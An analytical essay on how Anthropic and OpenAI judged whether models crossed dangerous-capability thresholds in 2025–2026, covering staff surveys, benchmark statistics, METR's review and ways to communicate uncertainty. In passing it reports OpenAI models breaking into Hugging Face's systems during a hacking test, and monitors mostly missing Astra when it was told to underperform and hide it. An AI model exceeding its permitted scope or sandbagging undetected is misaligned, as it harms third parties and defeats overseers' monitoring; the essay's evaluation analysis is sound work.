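Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, called AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company. Anthropic had used automated tasks to rule this out for earlier models. A model that couldn't do the small tasks a junior researcher does every day could hardly do the whole job, so a low score was strong evidence that the model was below the threshold. If a model scored high, Anthropic had to look more closely before deciding.

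Claude Opus 4.5 reached that point in late 2025. Anthropic's system card reports that it scored 0.604 on a suite of research tasks, where the limit was 0.6, but gives no confidence interval. If scores varied as much across those tasks as across the ten in the invented example, Anthropic would have needed about 20,000 tasks to put a score of 0.604 two standard errors above the limit. A score of 0.596 would have been practically the same evidence of the model's ability, but it would have been enough to clear the model under the rule.

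A set of 45 software problems tested for a lower level of ability, which was doing most tasks that take an engineer two to eight hours. Opus 4.5 scored 21 and Opus 4.6 scored 21.24, both just below the limit of an average of 22.5 problems solved. But if a model gets the same result on most problems every time it tries them, as agents often do, 21 out of 45 gives a 95% upper bound of about 60% on its success rate, so neither result could rule out a rate above 50% on problems of this kind.

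| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Software problems solved, out of 45 | 21 | 21.24 |
| Best speed-up of a piece of AI code (limit: 100 times) | 252 times | 190 times, or 427 with experimental agent software |
| Staff surveyed | 18 | 16 |
| Staff who first answered that it could replace a junior researcher, now or within three months | 0 | 5 |
| Median estimate of productivity gain | 100% | 100% |
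| Mean estimate of productivity gain | 220% | 152% |

The code speed-up task shows a large elicitation gap. Experimental agent software more than doubled Opus 4.6's best result, taking it past the level that Anthropic estimates would need 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic took this as a sign that current tools were partly responsible for limiting the model's performance. The company usually reported the best of about 30 runs, and it counted scores from any version saved during training. Both practices make false alarms more likely, which is reasonable for a danger test.

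Anthropic judged that neither Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, but it wrote of Opus 4.5 that confidently ruling out its thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult". After Opus 4.6 saturated most of these tasks, Anthropic said they no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out the threshold and that it would probably stop using them. It called the case that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold weaker than for any earlier model, described the result as a "gray zone", and said that models in the near future would very likely be able to cross the threshold.

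### Asking the staff

That judgement on Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic argues that measuring how a model changes real research may be cheaper and more accurate than building a fixed set of tasks. This is a reasonable response to the shortage of long tasks. A researcher who has used a model for weeks may know that it loses track of a large codebase or picks needlessly complicated solutions, which a test of a few hours could easily miss.

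For Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed 18 people, most of them among the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool. Each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work. Anthropic decided in advance that it would treat the threshold as ruled out if fewer than half of them thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher's job and the median productivity gain was below threefold. None thought the model had crossed the threshold, though two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats. The limit of half was very lenient, since eight of the 18 could have said yes without reaching it.

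For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed a broader group, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. It asked whether better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven of the 16 respondents said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic had not set a limit in advance this time. Staff then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given answers that seemed inconsistent, such as saying the model couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final result as none out of 16.

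METR reviewed this evidence after Anthropic used it again in its February 2026 Risk Report, a new kind of publication that assesses the danger from all its models together. METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The correct result was that 15 people thought replacement was unlikely and one had not directly answered.

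METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found an equally significant problem with the answer options. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so the survey would have been unanimous even if all of them had believed there was a 40% chance. At 40%, safeguards are justified under the expected-cost rule if a missed capability is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. METR suggested adding an answer for less than 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

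The survey's framing may also have encouraged low answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input on whether to rule the threshold in or out, and the table with the key question was labelled as covering capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied high risk, so the follow-up could lower the count but not raise it. If any of the other eleven had also misunderstood the question, nobody corrected them. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. Based on its own trials with software developers, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

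Even if everyone had understood the question and answered honestly, zero yes answers out of 16 gives a 95% upper bound of 17% on the share of similar staff who would say yes. The probability that the model is over the threshold could be very different from that share, because colleagues use the same tools and hear the same stories about the model, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors were 0.3, the 16 answers would carry about as much information as three independent ones.

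A larger survey would make the result depend less on who was asked, though it wouldn't remove that shared error. The mean estimate of productivity gains fell from 220% for Opus 4.5 to 152% for Opus 4.6, which more likely reflects the change in respondents than a worse model. Larger surveys are practical, since Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers for a study of how AI was changing their work.

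METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the months that Opus 4.6 had been in public use without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of research. That outside evidence is strong, but most of it didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. (Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, under the terms of the pilot, but it removed nothing.)

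A staff survey is therefore more useful as a warning than as evidence that a model lacks a capability. If five of 16 researchers think a model could soon do a junior colleague's job, the company should investigate, as Anthropic did. Unanimous doubt is much less informative, especially when the respondents work for the company that wants to release the model.

If the verdict on Opus 4.6 was wrong, it missed a capability, but Anthropic's actions reduced the harm such a mistake could do. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required ASL-3 security, which the model already had, and a written case that the risk from a misaligned model was acceptable. Anthropic wrote such a case anyway, titled the Sabotage Risk Report, and put the risk at very low but not negligible. Anthropic (2026) explained that it didn't want to rely only on assessments that were more subjective than it would like.

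The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model could be released under ASL-3, but that the system for deciding this had broken down. Mowshowitz added that every other developer's system was worse.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its thresholds

Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, the same month it released Opus 4.6. It had hoped that a crossed threshold would give it clear evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Anthropic (2026) says the levels turned out to be much more ambiguous than expected, so its own doubts weakened its public case. Governments had also been slow to act, and one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards Anthropic had sketched for the highest levels. Anthropic says it could have defined those safeguards to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

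The policy had already been moving away from fixed tests. Its first version required a buffer between the models Anthropic tested and a dangerous one, expressed as a sixfold increase in scale. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company dropped this requirement in October 2024 because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, partly because its best tests changed so often, and instead required a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold.

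In the 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It asks developers for strong arguments that their systems are safe, and acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes the new version as a plan of action, not a set of commitments.

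An argument can include evidence that no single test score captures, such as months of public use, but its uncertainty is harder to express. Two reviewers can accept every fact in an argument and still disagree about how likely its conclusion is, whereas an outsider can recalculate the uncertainty interval for a task suite's results, as the reanalysis of METR's data showed.

### From a researcher's job to the rate of progress

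The earlier AI-research threshold concerned a single junior job. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated AI research.

The second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at double the normal rate, meaning two years of progress in one. If more computing and better methods together normally produce a ninefold gain per year, the doubled rate is 81-fold, not 18-fold. Anthropic compares progress with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. It also has to be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling and that continuing the trend would speed up progress even more.

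Anthropic changed this definition twice in five months. In April it clarified that it meant doubling AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it decided that AI would not cross the threshold by making research much faster if other obstacles kept the overall rate of progress constant, because that trend might well continue without accelerating. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of rapid self-improvement, which it says has been difficult to define.

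The new definition covers a danger that a test of one job could miss. METR had pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose the direction of that research. But the bar is much higher than replacing an entry-level researcher, so a dangerous capability is more likely to be missed if serious danger begins below that bar. Anthropic suggests in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

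Measuring a rate of progress also takes time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz estimates that 1.5 points on Anthropic's own capability index correspond to about a month of progress. Suppose individual models typically land three points above or below the trend, or about two months ahead or behind. The difference between two models then has a standard error of about 4.2 points. If the rate of progress doubles, the newer model gains an extra 1.5 points for every month between them, so it takes almost six months for the extra gain to exceed two standard errors. By then, AI would have made as much progress as it would have made in nearly a year at the old pace. Anthropic can act sooner if it expects a doubling, but it would then be relying on judgement.

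Nor can Anthropic observe how fast progress would have been without AI. It has to estimate this, and the estimate can decide the verdict.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic applied the revised thresholds in its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers its models up to July 15. It judged that the models had not crossed the AI-research threshold and that the risk was low. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its products, and that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2* (2026) reports that the company also saw signs that its models' ability to automate research and development was accelerating.

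The report introduced a test called CoBench, which Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. CoBench measures how often a model can find the root cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. An unreleased model called Model 2 had the best score, 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

If the problems were independent, about 13 would be enough to show that a score like this was below 85%, so sampling error is probably not the main weakness. The 85% mark is a judgement about how diagnosing old problems relates to doing research, and it could easily be wrong by more than the sampling error. Anthropic also left out problems that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could reliably solve, and a different filter would change the percentages.

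The argument about acceleration relied on the capability index. Most models were on the trend line, but Mythos Preview was several months ahead of it. Under the new definition, a jump counts towards the threshold only if automation is a plausible cause, and Anthropic believes that AI assistance did not cause this one.

Mowshowitz agreed that the models couldn't yet replace Anthropic's researchers, but found it hard to believe that AI had contributed as little to progress as the steady trend implied. One possible explanation is that progress is getting harder and AI is offsetting the added difficulty. The July definition excludes this case, so Anthropic could accept the explanation and still conclude that the threshold had not been crossed.

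Anthropic argues in its defence that a doubling of progress is only an early warning. It worries most about a year in which AI advances by the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in scale. This leaves some room to detect a doubling late, but how much depends on how quickly progress would accelerate. Keeping Model 2 inside the company doesn't reduce this risk, because a model would speed up AI development through Anthropic's own research.

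In May 2026, Anthropic also redefined its novel-weapons threshold. A model now crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists to design and deploy a new weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19. Anthropic compares this with what the team could have done using the best AI models of 2023. Because that baseline is fixed, gradual increases in danger still show up in the comparison. The company says the new wording better matches the threat it is concerned about. Mowshowitz accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that Anthropic will overlook other routes to a weapon.

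In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Significant help isn't enough to cross the threshold, so the judgment depends on how much help counts as replacing an expert. The August report rated the weapons risks as low, with substantial uncertainty.

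Here too, an error in the verdict is more likely to be a missed capability than a false alarm, though the safeguards partly make up for this. Anthropic still commits to maintaining protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against the simpler weapons threat. But its plan to extend them to more uses is tied to the novel-weapons threshold, so wrongly judging a model to be below that threshold could delay the extension.

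Readers can't tell from a rating such as "low" how likely Anthropic thinks a missed capability is. Mowshowitz notes that the company has no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium", and says that the August report retroactively changed a February rating from "very low" to "low". The two ratings could justify different safeguards if they mean probabilities of 1% and 5%, or the same safeguards if they mean 0.01% and 0.05%.

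Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to change a threshold that a model crosses harmlessly, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't. That could reduce both false alarms and missed dangers if the company's judgement is good. But Mowshowitz would still prefer Anthropic to honour thresholds that seem mistaken, because a company rushing to release a model will tend to find reasons why a crossing shouldn't count.

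## OpenAI's decision that Astra was Critical

In August 2026 OpenAI faced the same kind of decision about a new model, Astra, and concluded that it had crossed the Critical threshold. OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous hacking ability. A model at the High level, such as Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

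Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. One is to find and exploit, without human help, zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about) of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The other is to devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. A hardened system has extra defences that make it difficult to attack.

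### From August 7 to September 3

On the night of August 6, after a few days of testing, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical capability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had only preliminary results and expert judgement, but it tightened its controls at once. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights, began monitoring all of its work as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI also told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

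On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. The Astra results were only part of the reason. The two-week pause followed an incident in which other OpenAI models, during a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already determined that Astra was Critical, but the company had then said only that it might be.

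OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, which no earlier OpenAI model had done. It released the model two days later, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying users. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

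### The evidence

The results below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | Size | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: known flaws in one browser component | 41 flaws | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench with newer flaws | 20 flaws | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym: known flaws in many programs | 869 challenges | 42.4% | 30.3% |
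| Sandbox Bench: mostly unknown flaws in software similar to what OpenAI uses | 22 challenges | 10 solved | 1 solved |
| Expert-led tests on widely used, hardened software | A browser and an operating system | Both compromised | Not reported |

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence than it looks. All 41 flaws are in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and they were public before the test. OpenAI thinks that Astra may have seen some of them in training. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different public flaw and used that. Each task also includes the flaw's location, so a perfect score wouldn't show that Astra can find unknown flaws, even if it had seen none of the 41 in training.

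OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's score fell to 39.0%, though it also found and used two zero-days. Some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's rules, so 39% may understate how well Astra did on the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 5.5% is too low because a limit on the number of turns cut off many of its attempts. It scored 11.5% when fewer attempts hit limits.

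With only 20 tasks, Astra's score is imprecise. If Astra always succeeds or always fails on a given task, the standard error is √(0.39 × 0.61 / 20), or about 11 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 16% to 62%. The standard error would be smaller if Astra's success rate varied less from task to task, but without task-by-task results, 11 points is the figure to use. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is more certain. Even using GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score, the gap is 27.5 points, about twice its standard error, which doesn't include the precision gained by giving both models the same tasks.

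The imprecision probably mattered little to the decision, because OpenAI didn't say what score on this test would suggest Critical capability, although it did give such scores for its biology tests. A bigger weakness is that all 20 flaws are in one piece of software, V8, so the test covers a single task family, while the threshold is about "many" systems. Adding more V8 flaws wouldn't fix this.

The expert-led tests came closest to the definition. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools. They supervised it only to ensure safety and check its results, and weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra could run up to 64 subagents and use the web.

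Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it attacked lacked some of the official release's defences. They asked Astra to try again on that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account in no more than 12 hours. A person had to notice the problem with the first browser version, but this corrected the test rather than helping with the attack. These two results are much better evidence for the Critical finding than any of the benchmark scores.

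### Irregular's outside test

Irregular, the security company whose method for setting capability levels was described earlier, also tested Astra before release. *FrontierCyber* describes Irregular's benchmark, which uses real phones, databases and other systems with no planted flaws, and keeps their normal defences where the test environment allows. The model gets a goal but no hint about where to look. Nobody knows in advance how hard each challenge is, so Irregular sorts the challenges into four bands by predicted difficulty.

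Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

If the challenges were independent, the standard error of Astra's overall score would be about 3 points. The difficulty predictions are much less reliable. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and the older model did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard.

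Astra failed all seven of Irregular's Elite challenges. If these were no harder than the Hard ones, that would happen only about 3% of the time, so they probably are harder. But with only seven challenges, the 95% upper bound on Astra's success rate at that level is 35%, so the test doesn't rule out that Astra would solve a quarter of such challenges.

Scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable either. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the older model solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%), compared with 15% on the version used for Astra. Irregular warns that challenges can become easier as flaws become public, so the fair comparison is 34 against 86.

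Irregular also ran ten long, multi-stage attack scenarios, which are more relevant to the second condition for Critical. Astra completed nine of them at least once, and its average success rate was 59%, up from 27%. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that Astra can do the same against hardened targets. OpenAI doesn't say which of the two conditions Astra met, though its plain-language summary of the finding closely matches the first.

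### What counts as hardened

Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", while OpenAI reported that Astra had compromised a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. These statements can both be true, because the companies tested different things under different conditions. Irregular's tests had no internet access, for example, and Irregular had turned off one of the main defences of the browser that Astra exploited. In OpenAI's test, Astra got past that defence. The 41 hours and dozens of subagents may also have made a difference, as the elicitation experiments suggest.

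Neither company defines "hardened", however. OpenAI's High threshold mentions "reasonably hardened" targets, so "hardened" in the Critical threshold presumably means something stronger. It is unclear whether it means what Irregular calls "fully hardened".

The definition of "hardened" affects the verdict more than sampling error does. If any system with ordinary commercial defences counts as hardened, many of Astra's 86 successes qualify, and the evidence that it can break into many systems is strong. But GPT-5.6 Sol had also found serious zero-days in phones and databases, and OpenAI rated that model only High. If OpenAI applied the threshold consistently, it was probably using a stricter definition. In that case, most or all of Irregular's successes no longer count, and the finding rests mainly on one browser and one operating system.

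Irregular's results are the best evidence of breadth, and OpenAI's expert-led tests are the best evidence of capability against strong defences. The first condition requires both at once, but no single test showed both.

### How many is "many"

One genuine success proves that a model can break into a hardened system. Weak prompts, a small computing budget and deliberate underperformance make a model look less capable, so they can't account for a success. They could account for a low score, which makes the Critical finding less open to doubt than the same system card's conclusion that Astra is below the Critical threshold in biology. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform and hide it, the company's monitors usually failed to notice.

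One success is much weaker evidence of how many systems are vulnerable. OpenAI's framework gives no number for "many", so the evidence required depends on what the word means. If it means at least half of all hardened critical systems, a developer would need five straight successes on randomly chosen systems to meet the 5% standard. Two straight successes show only that the share is at least 22% at that standard.

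Even that figure is valid only if OpenAI tried no other targets. The system card describes targets "including" a browser and an operating system, but doesn't give a total. If Astra had succeeded on two out of ten, the lower bound would be about 4%. OpenAI also chose its targets deliberately, so they aren't a random sample.

"Many" could also mean a number of systems rather than a share. If there are a thousand hardened critical systems, 4% is 40, which most people would call many. Two successes out of ten would then be enough if the sample were random. A browser and an operating system are also unusually important targets, because so many other systems depend on them. A flaw in one widely used browser could do more harm than flaws in twenty obscure programs, and a count of systems wouldn't reflect that.

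OpenAI's verdict therefore seems right about the danger, although the published evidence doesn't fully show that Astra meets the "many" in OpenAI's definition of Critical. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, dismissed the perfect ExploitBench score and noted Irregular's limits, but still agreed that Astra was Critical. If the definition had specified how many systems, and of what kind, outsiders could have checked the verdict rather than only agreeing or disagreeing with OpenAI's judgement.

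### Acting before the tests were finished

OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a finding. If it had waited for the finding before tightening controls, Astra would have spent those weeks under weaker ones, at a company whose models had recently broken out of a test.

OpenAI estimated that its provisional monitoring added about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models, and it reported that the new security requirements were very costly and delayed research. But it could have relaxed most of these safeguards if later tests had shown that Astra wasn't Critical, whereas it couldn't have undone a break-in. If missing a Critical capability would be 20 times as bad as a month of unnecessary controls, the expected-cost rule favours the controls whenever the probability of Critical capability is above about 5%. The preliminary results were strong enough to alarm OpenAI's own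 experts, so the probability was likely well above that.

OpenAI built a similar preference into the monitoring. When the system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false positive. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

Acting early also made it easier for OpenAI to reach an honest verdict. By September 1 it had already taken many of the steps a Critical finding would require, so it had less to gain from explaining the evidence away. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. By the time it called Astra Critical, it considered the safeguards good enough for release, so the finding never forced a halt, and the large training run had restarted four days earlier. A sceptic could suspect that OpenAI delayed the finding to avoid a halt, but it may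 simply have needed that long to finish the tests. The public record doesn't show whether it could have reached the verdict sooner.

A deadline for the verdict would have answered that suspicion. OpenAI also didn't say in advance what results would let it lift the provisional controls. A developer that takes provisional action should set both the deadline and the criteria for lifting controls at the start, for the same reason that a sequential test needs its stopping rule set in advance. Otherwise it may drop the controls when they become inconvenient, or keep them long after the evidence stops supporting them.

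Keeping the safeguards also does harm, and after release some of it falls on users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). At launch, Astra also refused to write the demonstration exploits that defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. OpenAI planned to loosen these limits for defenders in the following weeks, which would reduce the harm from a false alarm without giving everyone the same access.

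## How to communicate the uncertainty

When OpenAI announced in August that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, readers couldn't tell whether the company thought this was a remote possibility or a probable one. A developer whose calculations are correct can still mislead executives, regulators and the public by how it words the result.

### How people read words for probability

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, uses set phrases for probabilities. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked more than 11,000 volunteers in 24 countries what probabilities these phrases conveyed in eight sentences from IPCC reports. "Very likely" should mean at least 90%, but most people took it to mean about 70%, according to Fordham University. Adding the numbers beside the words helped in every country, and for the most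 extreme phrases it doubled the share of readings that matched the official meaning.

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment that tested phrases from US intelligence reports on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. When participants saw a phrase without numbers, 59% of their best estimates fell within its official range. When the range followed the phrase in brackets, 82% did. A link to a table of definitions raised the figure only to 64%, and fewer than half of the people given the link clicked on it. A developer that defines its terms in an appendix should therefore assume that most readers won't look them up.

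### Ranges and trust

Developers may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in Britain, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Some participants read only a figure, such as the number of unemployed people. Others also saw a numerical range, or a statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

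The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in its source. The sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and in the source by 0.21. In another test, with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, adding a range to the unemployment rate had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results with Covid-19 statistics and 10,519 people.

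However, doubling or halving the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. A developer should therefore say what the range implies, for example that it includes the danger threshold.

These experiments were about official statistics, and people may be more suspicious of a company reporting on its own product. People can also trust a number and still make a bad decision with it.

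Executives and regulators have more practice with numbers than most of the participants did, and they can ask questions. In Wintle and colleagues' study, more numerate people kept closer to the official meanings. But *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) found that even intelligence analysts understood official phrases less well than a scale built from the way people use the words. One IPCC author told Verma, Howgego and Padma that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the panel's phrases, citing the lack of serious objections. That is weak evidence, since people who misread a phrase usually don't know it.

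Budescu's earlier American studies found that people interpreted the climate phrases differently depending on their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. An executive who wants to release a model could similarly take "unlikely" to mean 5% when the evaluators meant 30%.

### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC and US intelligence agencies both use seven-step scales for likelihood. The agencies' scale comes from *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

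| IPCC phrase | Probability | US intelligence phrase | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

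Neither scale suits danger thresholds well. In the ten-task example, the cut-off for adding safeguards is 5%. The IPCC's "very unlikely" covers probabilities on both sides of that cut-off. The intelligence agencies' "very unlikely" lies entirely above it, so the phrase would describe only models that need safeguards, even though it sounds as if they don't.

Both systems rate confidence separately from likelihood. The IPCC has five confidence levels, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree, according to changingclimate.ca's *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*. US analysts use low, moderate and high. The 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons used such terms without explaining them, according to the National Intelligence University. Since 2007, the directive has required analysts to give the basis for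 their confidence.

Two models can have the same estimated probability of being over a threshold, based on very different evidence. A 10% estimate might come from a hundred varied tasks or mostly from a prior. Anthropic described its verdict on Mythos 5 as much less clear than earlier ones, but readers can't tell from that description whether the danger had become more likely or the evidence had become weaker.

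In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2017), Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that "confidence" mixes three things: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people could disagree, and how much further study could change the estimate. They gave 223 national security officials scenarios such as a hostage rescue, and varied these three things along with the probability that the intelligence was right (for example, that the hostages were at the suspected site). Each affected the officials' judgements. When analysts agreed, officials' support for gathering more information averaged 5.2 on a seven-point scale if further study could change the estimate, and 4.3 if it couldn't. A plain statement of how much new results could change the estimate is therefore more useful than the label "low confidence" to a developer deciding whether to build more tasks.

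### "Cannot rule out" and "no evidence of"

"Cannot rule out" means only that the evidence didn't meet some standard. It fits a 1% probability as well as a 60% one.

Suppose a developer runs 12 independent tasks once each, sets the danger threshold at a 30% success rate, and wants at most a 1% chance of missing the capability. Ruling the capability out would take 13 straight failures, so the developer can't rule it out whether the model fails all 12 tasks or solves four. But with a flat prior on the success rate, the probability that the model is over the threshold is about 1% if it fails all 12 and 65% if it solves four.

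Negative wording may add to the confusion. Wintle and colleagues found that people's estimates varied much more for "unlikely" than for "likely". In an earlier experiment they describe, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it was said to have "some possibility" of working as when its effect was called "quite uncertain", though other people gave the two phrases the same probability. None of these studies tested "cannot rule out", but a developer could easily influence readers by choosing between that phrase and "may have".

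The phrase "no evidence of" a capability has a different problem, because a weak test can miss a capability that the model has. A model with a 30% success rate fails both of two independent tasks about half the time. A small computing budget can also hide a capability. For example, if AISI had capped its 20-hour simulated network attack at 10 million tokens, it would have found no evidence that any model could complete it.

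A developer can communicate the uncertainty better by reporting how likely the test was to detect a model at the danger threshold. For example, if the threshold is a 30% success rate and the model fails ten independent tasks, the developer could write that a model at the threshold would have had a 97% chance of solving at least one.

### "At least 16 hours"

METR reported the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours". If it had given a point estimate of, say, 20 hours, people might have compared it with other models' horizons and extended the trend, although the suite had only five tasks that long. By contrast, METR gives GPT-5's horizon as around 2 hours and 17 minutes. This looks accurate to the minute, but the choice of tasks alone can change such estimates by a factor of two.

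But "at least" can mislead too, because it suggests that 16 hours is a lower bound, when the 95% interval for Mythos Preview started at 8.5 hours. A reader with a 12-hour threshold might conclude that the model had certainly crossed it, even though the interval included 12 hours. A clearer version would be: "Our best estimate is above 16 hours, which is longer than this suite can measure reliably. The 95% interval is 8.5 to 55 hours, and its upper end is an extrapolation."

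### A statement for the ten-task example

The developer in the ten-task example could publish this:

> We tested whether this model's average success rate on tasks of this kind exceeds 30%, the level at which our framework requires action. The model made eight attempts at each of ten expert-built tasks and succeeded in 12 of 80 attempts, or 15%. Seven of the successes were on one task. Counting each task as one observation, the 90% interval runs from near 0% to 31%, so it includes the threshold. We used one agent program, one prompt and one computing budget, and did no extra training. A better set-up might raise the score by zero, five or ten percentage points, which we treat as equally likely. On that assumption, and with no prior view about the success rate, the probability that the model is over the threshold is about 17%. If our set-up was already the best possible, it is about 6%. We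 consider missing this capability 19 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, so we add safeguards if the probability is above 5%, and we are adding them for this model. If we had tested four more tasks and the model had failed every attempt at them, the probability would have been about 4%, and we would not have added the safeguards.

The upper end of the interval is also the one-sided 95% bound from the earlier calculation. A real statement should also include the computing budget and whether the score was still rising when the model reached that limit.

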